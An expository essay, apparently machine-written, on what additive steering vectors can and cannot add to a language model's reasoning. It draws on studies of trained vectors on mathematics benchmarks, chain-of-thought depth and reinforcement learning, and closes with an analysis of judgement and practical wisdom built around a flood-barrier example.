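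The edit worked only in models that had learned to write down every intermediate state. When Shih and colleagues made the same edit in the original model and in one they had fine-tuned on the same moves with only the final answers, both models stayed at chance.

Adding a fixed vector cannot by itself reverse a bit. Suppose the residual stream represents the bit as −1 or +1 along a direction u. Reversing it requires adding 2u in the first case and subtracting 2u in the second. Adding 2u every time turns −1 into +1, but it turns +1 into +3 instead of −1. A fixed vector can therefore set the bit to the same value on every input, but reversing it would require a separate mechanism in the weights.

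Shih and colleagues compared their edit with a function vector for the same task, which produced the intended next state on 64.3% of new items. The two methods look similar when judged by output alone, but only 5.7–13.4% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional space, so most of it was not a direct change to the bit they had located. They also built a separate function vector for each visible position and added or subtracted it according to the current value of the bit. The choice of vector and sign therefore already contained information about the state, so 64.3% overstates what one constant vector could do.

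Shih and colleagues tested truly fixed function vectors on two word tasks, with 64 test prompts each. Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B translated English words into Spanish. As a reference, they replaced the state at the last token with the one from a correct prompt at every remaining layer, and both models then preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts. Replacing the state at only one layer produced less than 2% of this effect, as did a vector shortened to the length of the natural change. The long vectors mentioned earlier, at 77 and 26 times that length, produced 54% of the effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. In Qwen, an equally long vector for a different task produced 67%, which suggests that much of the long vector's effect in that model had little to do with its content.

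In another test, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. They found no evidence that the models had quickly turned the vector into a task state that could persist without it.

Shih and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. The state-tracking tasks are artificial, and the model writes out every state. They studied a single word task at a single layer in each model, and chose that task and layer because steering worked well there. They edited only the last token of the prompt, so the natural task state might be at another position, be spread over several, or form in later layers. They call the effective vectors unnatural based only on a comparison of the size of the change at that layer.

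### A direction for being on the right track

A vector might improve reasoning without supplying any particular middle term, by pushing the model towards the state it is in when its reasoning is going well. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ChainSearch* with a transformer of 3 million weights that they trained on a number game, in which the player combines some of six numbers to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, a good first move is 10 × 50 = 500, because 500 − 75 = 425. The move 6 × 75 = 450 leads to a dead end, so the model has to go back.

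Linear classifiers could predict from the model's activations whether its final answer would be right. Their score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution. Nwadike and colleagues then steered attention heads with three kinds of vector and compared the answers to 256 test problems with and without steering. A contrastive vector corrected 5 wrong answers and spoiled 4 right ones. A vector trained directly to make correct answers more likely corrected 5 and spoiled 3. A vector taken from the classifiers, added at all 22 heads, corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Steering other components did not consistently help, and more frequent steering changed more answers, mainly for the worse.

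This is what we would expect from the argument about middle terms. Being on the right track may look similar across problems, but the step that gets the model there depends on the numbers in each problem. However, a tiny network that has learned only one game probably has few unused modes for a vector to switch on, whereas trained vectors have considerably raised the mathematics scores of larger language models, as the next section describes.

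### Writing as extra depth

The argument changes if the model can write before it answers. Once it has written "Pelé was born in Brazil", "Brazil" enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so the model can use the whole network for the second lookup. A fixed vector that makes the model more likely to write out its steps can therefore lead it to produce a different middle term for each question, even though the vector contains none of those terms.

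*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) proposes counting the extra steps by measuring the longest chain of dependent calculations between one readable point, such as a written token, and the next. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that this length is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer. Steering does not change this length, but it can change how many of these chains the model runs in sequence.

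In GPT-2-XL, an immediate answer depends on at most 48 consecutive layers. If the model writes 100 tokens first, the longest chain can run through 101 × 48 = 4,848 layers. Each token still passes through 48 layers, although attention has more text to read. Between passes, only the chosen token returns to the first layer. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it can convey at most 16 bits, whereas the residual stream has 1,600 entries. Later positions can also read the internal states of earlier positions through attention, but only at the same layer depth or deeper.

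Complexity theory describes what chain of thought adds as inputs get longer. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside this class. Deciding whether two points in a network are connected is probably outside it, according to *Let Me Think!* (2025).

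| Written steps for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Up to a polynomial in n | All problems in P, the class that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

The second row comes from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) and the third from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The proofs of the positive results typically make the transformer imitate a simple computer. The transformer writes the machine's current state as tokens, and each further stretch of text carries out one step and records the new state. Li and colleagues showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that written steps can replace layers.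 *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result as meaning that, without written steps, such problems would need a proportional number of layers.

Extra layers add more power than the same small number of written steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that a transformer can solve the connection problem if its depth grows with log n. Writing out log n steps is probably not enough. This gives some theoretical support to the idea that looping helps Astra, though the theorem is not about that model.

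These theorems have limits that matter for steering. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, although nearly all experts expect it to be. The results also concern inputs of growing length, so they do not establish whether a particular model can answer a particular two-hop question. Most importantly, the positive results show only that suitable weights exist. A frozen model that generates more tokens gets extra serial steps, but it can use them only if its weights implement a useful step.

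In experiments, written steps matter most for serial problems. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports gains only on benchmarks of that kind. It also cites an earlier experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning a model with 6 billion weights to answer without intermediate steps cut its accuracy from 20.6% to 5.2%.

### When longer reasoning counts as new inference

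Steering vectors can lengthen a model's reasoning. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff and colleagues made models backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples more often by adding vectors, and less often by subtracting them. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a vector built from a single pair of long and short solutions that lengthened or shortened a model's answers to GSM8K problems while accuracy stayed about the same.

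Longer reasoning only sometimes improves a model's answers. *ThinkEdit* (2025) reports that steering towards longer reasoning raised the GSM8K accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter model by about 10%. On harder material there was no clear trend, and very long reasoning often lowered accuracy.

A model may also write steps that play no part in reaching its answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) distinguishes these decorative steps from the ones the model uses. An experimenter can check for them by changing an intermediate result in the text and seeing whether the answer changes to match, much as Shih and colleagues did with the hidden bit. Suppose the model writes "Pelé was born in Brazil" and the experimenter replaces "Brazil" with "Peru". If the model still answers "Brasília", it probably did not use that sentence to reach the answer.

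We can reasonably say that a steered model has made a new inference when it writes an intermediate result specific to the problem, uses it, and reaches a conclusion that it did not reach in its shorter answers. By that standard, a fixed vector can lead to new multi-step inference over the answer as a whole. But the vector changes the number and kind of steps the model takes, while the frozen weights carry out each one. If a plain request to reason step by step leads to the same conclusion, the vector has elicited a procedure that the model already had.

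The accuracy of each step limits how much a model can gain from a longer chain of reasoning. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors and no corrections, completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A vector that makes the model check its work more often could improve these odds, provided the model can already distinguish mistakes from correct steps.

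## Why can trained steering vectors raise mathematics scores so much?

The most impressive results for additive steering come from mathematics. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues added one vector at the end of every layer of a frozen model and trained only those vectors. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose model, solved 0.63% of the school problems in GSM8K before training and 73.84% with the vectors. Training all of its weights in the same way gave 78.91%. The vectors contain about 43,000 numbers in total, compared with the model's 1.5 billion weights, and are the same for every question.

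If a fixed vector can only bring out existing abilities, a model that solved fewer than 1% of problems before steering must already have had the means to solve most of them. This seems implausible at first, so the rise in scores is the strongest apparent counterexample to the claim that steering cannot supply missing computation.

Sinii and colleagues trained the vectors with reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model wrote several solutions, and a program gave a reward of 1 to each solution with the right answer inside a box (a typesetting command that marks a final result) and 0 to the rest. Training then adjusted the vectors to make the rewarded solutions more likely. The only solutions used in training were the model's own.

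Sinii and colleagues trained four models separately on GSM8K and on the harder MATH problems, then tested each version on both sets. Across the 16 comparisons, steering vectors scored at most 7 points below full tuning, and scored higher in five. The researchers suggest that training so few numbers protects against overfitting.

They conclude that the base model already had the reasoning skills. However, they interpret their scores under what they call a "working assumption", that a vector can only amplify features the network already contains. This assumption leads to the same conclusion whatever the scores are. Without it, the vectors could have built something new, which the theorems on trained biases show to be possible in principle. To tell which happened, we need separate evidence of what the base model can do.

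### How much of the gain is answer format?

The 0.63% figure counts only the right answers that the base model put in a box, so it can miss right answers written elsewhere. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the same model scores 68.5% on GSM8K when its prompt contains four worked examples. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026), the base model scored 51.9% when another language model judged whether its answers were right.

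| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, right answer must be in a box | 0.63% | 1.51% |
| Base model, another model judges the answer | 51.9% | 39.1% |
| Base model, four worked examples in the prompt | 68.5% | 35.0% |
| Trained vectors | 73.84% | 51.39% |
| All weights trained | 78.91% | 44.48% |

On GSM8K, four worked examples raise the score about 93% as much as the vectors do. The research teams used different question samples and settings, so a gap of a few points means little. Worked examples show the model how to write out a solution as well as what format to use, but they don't change its weights, and four of them can hardly teach arithmetic to a model that doesn't know any. Most of the gain on GSM8K therefore comes from eliciting ability the model already has.

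Format cannot explain the whole gain on MATH, where the base model scored 12 to 16 points higher with the vectors than with a judge or with worked examples. It also cannot explain the whole gain in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to answer questions. The vectors raised that model's GSM8K score from 66.03% to 87.22%.

Repeated attempts give another measure of what a base model can do. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model specialised in mathematics, up to 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. It solved 64.5% of them on a single attempt, and found at least one right answer for 76.2% within two attempts, 83.8% within four and 96.2% within 256. In a follow-up study, Sinii and colleagues trained vectors for this model, which then solved 79.8% of the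 same set on one attempt. The vectors therefore raised the score about as much as one or two extra attempts would, provided that someone could tell which attempt was right.

Chen and colleagues also counted a response as correct if any boxed expression in it matched the reference answer, not only the final one. This raised the base model's scores on every benchmark they used. They interpret part of the gain from short reinforcement learning as better presentation of answers.

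### Starting the answer with "To"

In a follow-up, Sinii and colleagues looked for the source of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. When a model samples, it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model, sampling | 14.3% |
| Base model, always taking the likeliest token | 24.8% |
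| One vector at the last layer, sampling | 29.4% |
| One vector at layer 14, sampling | 40.0% |
| Vectors at all layers, sampling | 42.9% |
| All weights trained, sampling | 43.8% |

A vector added at the last layer has no later layers to act on, so it can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely, in much the same way at every position. The vector that Sinii and colleagues trained there boosted the token "To" most, and its effect was concentrated on the first word of the answer. When they removed the vector and put "To" at the start of the base model's answer instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Starting with a phrase such as "To find the area, we" probably leads the model to set out a method, although they did not test this explanation.

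Sinii and colleagues say that the last-layer vector closes more than half of the gap between the base model and full training, measured from the base model's sampling score of 14.3%. The base model reaches 24.8% without any new skills if it always writes its most probable token, and measured from that score, the vector closes only about a quarter of the gap. Training therefore raises scores partly by reducing randomness. Consistent with this, some single-layer vectors did as well as the full set once the models stopped sampling.

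In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the pattern was similar but weaker. The last-layer vector mainly promoted "Step" as the first word. When the model always chose the most likely token, starting the answer with "Step" worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that a fixed vector is still added after the first word, so it disturbs the later steps too.

Like the last-layer vector, the vector at the penultimate layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which works mainly through the MLP, promoted "To". It also promoted words about process, such as "calculations" where the base model would have written "solution". Elsewhere it promoted line breaks and the marks that open Python comments, which often come before a block of mathematics. Sinii and colleagues think the process words may keep the model from ending its answer too early. A longer answer also gives the model extra serial steps.

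These findings support the view that vectors switch the model into a better way of using what it already has. But the evidence is strongest for the layers that contribute least to the higher scores. The single vector at layer 14 closed 87% of the gap between the base model's sampling score and the score after full training. Sinii and colleagues say that the mechanisms of such middle-layer vectors are harder to determine, and nobody has shown that these vectors work by promoting useful words.

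### How little has to change

A successful change can need very few trained numbers, which is one reason to expect elicitation in the middle layers too. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers (26 bytes), which raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. They used a tiny form of LoRA that changes the weights along fixed directions, so this isn't additive steering. But 26 bytes are too few to encode a method of solving word problems. That method must come from the original weights, and the 13 numbers select it or make it more reliable.

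The starting score again depends on how one measures it. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues took the baseline from another team's evaluation, in which the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training. Training thirteen numbers then added less than 4 points. But across six benchmarks, it raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full tuning. Morris and colleagues also say that similar problems may have appeared in the Qwen models' pretraining data, in which case some of the improvement may come from memory.

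With supervised training, where the model learns to imitate given solutions, a model with 13 trained numbers scored only 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the information each method has to store. A given solution contains many details, such as its wording, and supervised training can't separate the ones that matter from the rest. A reward contains at most one bit per attempt, and that bit depends only on whether the answer was right.

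Vectors can also reproduce most of the effect of reinforcement learning on other tasks. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) fully trained models on mathematics, science, programming or following instructions, then trained one fixed vector per layer to make the original model imitate the result. On most tasks the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* reports that in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, vectors trained directly on a reward produced a larger gain than full reinforcement learning.

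The trained vectors of Cai and colleagues lie mostly outside the directions in which the base model's states vary most. A random vector would have 10% of its squared length in the top tenth of these directions, but the trained vectors had only 1–2%. Vectors confined to the top 30% did not recover the gain. The useful vectors therefore push the model in ways that ordinary text rarely does. This would happen if they flipped a mode switch that stays in one position on ordinary text. It would also happen if they made the model compute something new, as in the earlier two-neuron example, where the entry c was always 0 until a vector changed it. The finding therefore doesn't decide between the two accounts.

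### Where vectors fall short

Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between related models. A transfer score of 1 means the receiving model gained as much as it does from its own vectors.

| Vectors from | Added to | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.34 |
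| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.74 |

Most transfers raised the score, so the computation that the vectors rely on seems to survive fine-tuning. Where a transferred vector lowered the score, it evidently relied on something that the other model's weights no longer did in the same way. A vector that contained a complete method of its own should have been less sensitive to such changes in the weights.

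LoRA sometimes did better than vectors. When trained and tested on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 6.6 points lower with vectors than with full tuning, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.1 points lower. LoRA reduced these gaps to 1.1 and 2.3 points. On MATH, LoRA still left Llama-3.1-8B 3.1 points behind, so Sinii and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they write that LoRA always bridges the remaining gap. They attribute LoRA's advantage to finer control over what enters the residual stream. Unlike a fixed vector, LoRA can change activations more on some inputs than on others.

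Cai and colleagues tested whether this dependence on the input matters. Their fixed vectors worked well in early and middle layers but poorly near the output, where few layers remain to turn the same added vector into different effects on different tokens. When they kept a single direction per layer but let its strength depend on the current state, results improved at all four late layers they tested. A control with as many trained parameters but a constant strength did not reproduce the improvement, so the extra parameters alone do not explain it.

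The training method of the teacher, the model that the vectors were trained to imitate, mattered even more. The vectors did much worse when the teacher had learned by a method other than reinforcement learning, and in some settings the steered model collapsed. Full training, LoRA and fixed vectors did about equally well when the teacher was close to the original model, but full training did best and fixed vectors worst when it was more distant. Cai and colleagues think that a larger difference between the models requires corrections that vary more with the input. If so, vectors match reinforcement learning because it changes a model in an unusually simple way, and one should not expect them to match training in general.

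### Knowing when to take each step

Venhoff and colleagues built a hybrid model that separates two things training might teach: how to carry out a step of reasoning and when to take it. They compared base models with thinking models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. In some pairs, the thinking model had learned by reinforcement learning from the base model's own attempts. In others, it had learned by distillation, which means imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1.

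First they sorted each thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, using a small network that finds recurring patterns in activations. Typical reasoning steps are checking an intermediate result, setting a subgoal and backtracking, which means abandoning one approach for another. For each category they trained a vector that makes the base model take that kind of step, along with a small network that sets the vector's strength.

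The hybrid then solved problems by comparing the two models' predictions for each token. If the predictions matched, it output that token. If they differed, a classifier used the thinking model's internal state to select a category, and the base model generated the token with that category's vector added. The base model produced the text, but the thinking model determined when to steer and which vector to use.

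On three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and thinking models for the four pairs that used reinforcement learning, but only 11% for the four that used distillation. The clearest comparison is between three thinking models that share the base model Qwen2.5-32B.

| How the thinking model learned | Gap recovered on GSM8K | Gap recovered on MATH500 |
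|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% |
| Distillation | 32% | 15% |
| Imitation of written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, while distillation teaches it new steps or changes existing ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may have captured the effects of distillation poorly.

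Answer format also complicates this GSM8K result. The hybrid raised Qwen2.5-32B from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K, but the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists 92.9% for the same base model with four worked examples, so a good prompt produces most of that improvement without any vectors. The MATH500 result is more informative because the hybrid reached 81.8%, while the base model scored only about 60% both in the experiment and with worked examples on the full MATH set.

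The classifier was essential. In two pairs that used reinforcement learning, with 1.5 and 32 billion weights, the complete hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random reduced the recovery to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random positions reduced it to 28% in the larger model and made the smaller model worse than its base. Replacing the trained vectors with random directions made both models worse than their bases.

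Deciding when to check a result is itself a computation, because it depends on the solution so far. In the hybrid, the thinking model's weights perform that computation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the base model can carry out the steps, but not that a fixed vector could get it to take them at the right moments.

Venhoff and colleagues steered only 5–12% of the tokens in the pairs that used reinforcement learning, and they argue that this carries too little information to determine the answers. But a choice among 15 categories can carry almost 4 bits, so 30 steered tokens could carry over 100 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only 10. The vectors were not built to encode numbers, so the thinking model probably did not pass on answers in this way. Still, the base model was steered exactly where the thinking model would have continued differently, which may have prevented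 many mistakes.

The fixed vectors in the two studies by Sinii and colleagues had no classifier, yet they came close to full training. So the base models' frozen weights must also have determined when to calculate and when to move on, and they apparently did this well enough for these benchmarks.

### A vector that works in only one of two models

The same vector can trigger a behaviour in one model and do nothing in a closely related one. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model often backtracks, typically with a sentence that begins "Wait", but the base model did not backtrack in the paper's experiments.

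The researchers ran the base model and the distilled model on the same written solutions. For each model, they built a contrastive vector by comparing its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each change of approach with its average activation over all the solutions. The two vectors closely resembled each other, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either vector to the distilled model made it backtrack more often, but neither had this effect on the base model.

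The vector did not notably favour the word "Wait" directly, so it did not work simply by making that word more likely. Vectors for other kinds of reasoning step and the average activation had less effect. Random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, but not as much as the vector did.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represented something relevant to backtracking, and that fine-tuning connected this representation to the behaviour. The base model apparently lacked that connection, and strengthening the representation did not supply it.

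Ward and colleagues used contrastive vectors, so a trained vector might still make the base model backtrack. They studied only one pair of models, and they measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", which could miss changes of approach that the base model expressed in other words. They also found the direction active in many places where the distilled model did not backtrack, and suspect that it is only one of several triggers.

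### Does reinforcement learning itself add ability?

A vector that matches reinforcement learning can have supplied new ability only if reinforcement learning supplied some in the first place. Researchers disagree about that, and much of the dispute concerns success over many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

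1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes good solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up with the trained model when both get many attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Across several model families, the trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

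Lucky guesses might have produced this result, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was correct throughout. They also found that the trained models' solutions were already fairly likely under the base model. Distillation, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve. This fits the results of Cai and Venhoff, whose vectors recovered much less when the other model had learned by imitation.

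Chen and colleagues confirm the decline but interpret it differently. In their main experiment, standard training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH problems from 64.5% to 77.5% on the first attempt but lowered it from 96.2% to 93.0% over 256 attempts. They attribute the loss to continued training on problems that the model can already solve, which concentrates its output on a few solutions. This loss can hide gains on other problems in the total score. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solvable.

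They also changed the training to concentrate on problems with no successes in eight tries. The resulting model matched or exceeded the base model over 256 attempts on all four benchmarks. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3%, came on a contest with 30 problems, a difference of three problems. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

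Studies of longer or more varied training also give evidence against a strict limit. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites a study in which prolonged reinforcement learning let a model solve some problems that its base model had not solved even with extensive sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a suitable order can also take a model beyond its base. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests models that can use tools. On one category of tasks, the base model did slightly better on the first attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the trained model led by 4 points after 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern, and this result is hard to explain by the trained model using existing solutions more often.

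Training that rewards a model's own correct answers cannot make progress if the model never produces one, as the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains. This formal argument for a limit is correct but rarely applies in full, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. The review concludes that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at selecting correct answers where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of the base model's abilities.

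*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. As in the previous section's calculation, the chance of a solution without errors shrinks with every step. A model that gets each step of a 40-step problem right 70% of the time would need about 1.6 million attempts on average to solve it once. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem on 13% of attempts. Training has then made a problem that was out of reach in practice solvable without adding any new steps. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

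A fixed vector might do the same by making a model more careful at every step. The mathematics results don't show whether this happened, because Sinii and colleagues reported average success per attempt and did not test whether the steered models solve problems that the base models fail in hundreds of attempts. Cai and colleagues did not try their vectors on open-ended writing or on long tasks with many decisions, where a program can't simply check a final answer.

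## How much of judgement, foresight and practical wisdom is computation?

The mathematics results concern problems with one right answer that a program can check. Decisions about a quarrel, a career or a flood barrier rarely have such an answer, and calling someone "wise" or "prudent" seems to describe their character as much as their ability to work things out. Steering might be a good way to make a model wiser if wisdom were mostly a matter of character, because added vectors can change a model's manner considerably. But the limits on what a vector can supply also apply to wisdom if it consists largely of getting things right.

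"Computation" here means any process that turns the details of a case into an answer that fits them. It can be fast and unconscious, as when a chess master sees a good move at a glance.

### What the words mean

Foresight is the ability to work out what may happen later and how likely it is. Judgement is the ability to tell which considerations matter in a particular case and how much, and to reach the conclusion they support. Practical wisdom is good judgement about how to live and act, all things considered, in the service of good ends. The three overlap. "Prudence", an older translation of Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, comes from the Latin for seeing ahead.

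In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle lists practical wisdom among five states through which the soul reaches truth, and leaves out opinion because it can be mistaken. So someone who is usually wrong about what to do lacks practical wisdom, however thoughtful they sound.

In a later chapter, *Of the uses of wisdom and prudence*, Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the power to find and carry out the means to any end, good or bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and moral virtue, which makes the end a good one. Someone can therefore lack practical wisdom because their aim is bad, like a clever swindler, or because they mean well but aren't clever enough to tell what would help. A vector that shifts a model's persona might plausibly change its aims, but making the model cleverer is harder.

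Swartwood, in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill*, compares a wise person to an expert dog trainer. The trainer knows what to do with many different dogs, and she gets it right because of what she notices about each one, not by luck. A wise person has the same kind of ability in deciding how to live. If a friend lies to her, she recognises that honesty matters most in this case and that a gentle but direct conversation is the way to restore it.

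Swartwood uses research on firefighters, chess players and other experts to divide practical wisdom into five abilities. Experts often recognise a good course of action at once because the situation resembles earlier ones. They can deliberate when recognition fails, and they can tell when to rely on each. They also know how to manage emotions that get in the way and how to improve through practice. On this account, wisdom is nearly all competence, since even managing one's emotions depends on identifying what will work.

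Swartwood acknowledges in a later paper that other philosophers see important differences between wisdom and expert skill. For example, a firefighter doesn't have to ask how putting out fires fits into a good life, whereas a wise person has to ask how all of their aims fit together. But some answers to the wise person's question are better than others, so this difference doesn't make wisdom a matter of manner.

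Psychologists put more weight on how people think. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) compares seven psychological accounts of wisdom. The accounts include accepting the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives, balancing interests and managing emotions. One, the Berlin Wisdom Model, also requires factual knowledge about human nature and life.

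Johnson and colleagues argue that people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve, for instance because nobody can list all the possible outcomes. People then rely on simple strategies, such as avoiding the worst case, and on metacognition (monitoring and directing their own thinking), which helps them choose between strategies that conflict.

One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague. This takes more than humility, because Daphne has to recognise that the colleague knows more about this patient's history and consider whether anything unusual about the patient makes the colleague's expertise less relevant. A cardiologist who deferred to everyone would seem just as humble but would sometimes harm her patients.

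For this reason, one training method that Johnson and colleagues suggest first teaches the model to recognise when a situation calls for humility, and then teaches it to act humbly. A fixed vector might make a model act humbly, but it adds the same push in every situation, so the model would still have to use its frozen weights to recognise when humility is appropriate.

### Dispositions and competence

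Each of the three traits combines dispositions, or habits of approach, with the competence to get the answer right.

| Trait | Dispositions | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Pausing, looking for facts on the other side | Telling which facts matter and weighing them correctly |
| Foresight | Asking what could happen later | Estimating how likely each outcome is and combining risks over time |
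| Practical wisdom | Caring about other people's interests, asking for advice | Recognising which aim matters most, whom to ask and what will work |

The value of a disposition depends on the competence behind it. Suppose a model considers later effects in a fraction d of cases. When it does, it decides correctly with probability c, and otherwise with probability g. Its overall chance of deciding correctly is

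dc + (1 − d)g.

If c is 90% and g is 50%, raising d from 20% to 90% raises the overall chance from 58% to 86%. If c is also 50%, the same change leaves the overall chance at 50%, even though the model now discusses later effects in almost every answer.

### Two flood barriers

Suppose that a flood barrier costs 10 and that a flood would cost 100. The barrier would prevent all the damage, and each site can flood only once. Site A has a 2% risk of flooding each year and will be in use for 10 years. Site B has a 4% risk each year and will be in use for 2 years. The chances of a flood are

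Site A: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%
Site B: 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%.

Without a barrier, the expected loss is 18.3 at Site A and 7.8 at Site B. A barrier that costs 10 is therefore worth building at A but not at B.

Suppose a model uses only the yearly risk and recommends a barrier whenever that risk is above some threshold. It ranks B above A. Steering the model towards caution lowers the threshold by the same amount for every site.

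| Threshold | Where the model recommends a barrier | Expected cost for both sites |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4% | Nowhere | 26.1 |
| Between 2% and 4% | Only at B | 28.3 |
| Below 2% | At both sites | 20.0 |

No threshold produces the right decisions, which would cost 17.8. A constant push can change how many barriers the model recommends, but it can't reverse the model's ranking of the sites.

The table also shows how easily someone could mistake caution for wisdom. Going from no barriers to barriers at both sites cuts the expected cost by 6.1, about three quarters of the possible saving. But the saving depends on the mix of sites. With one site like A and nine like B, the expected cost is 88.9 with no barriers and 100 with barriers everywhere, so the same push increases the expected cost.

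A real language model might get these sites wrong for a different reason. Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives 20% and 8%, which is accurate enough here and easy for current models. A model that ranks B above A may therefore be able to do the calculation but leave out how long each site will be in use. A vector that makes it take this into account every time could correct both decisions, because the frozen weights would then produce a different figure for each site.

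Real planning is less neat than this example. Johnson and colleagues write, "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom." In practice, nobody knows the yearly risk exactly, and a flood may kill people as well as cost money, so the right decision is harder to find and sometimes harder to define. But it still depends on how the facts of each site combine, so adding the same amount of caution everywhere remains a poor substitute for working out what each site needs.

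### What a wisdom vector captures

If an experimenter computes a contrastive vector from wise and unwise answers to many questions about flood barriers, the vector contains only the average difference between the two sets.

The decision itself can disappear in this average. Suppose the model's state contains +u when an answer recommends a barrier and −u when it advises against one. Half the questions concern sites like A and half concern sites like B. The wise answers then contain +u and −u equally often, and so do the unwise answers, which give the opposite advice each time. The difference along u is

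(½u − ½u) − (−½u + ½u) = 0.

The vector contains whatever the wise answers have in common, such as measured sentences, mentions of risk and questions about the future. It has no information about whether to build, although that is what separates good advice from bad in this example.

If the set of questions is unbalanced, the vector also pushes the model towards the answer that is wise more often. If 80% of the sites resemble A, the wise answers average 0.6u and the unwise ones −0.6u. The vector then contains the difference, 1.2u, which pushes the model towards recommending barriers at every site.

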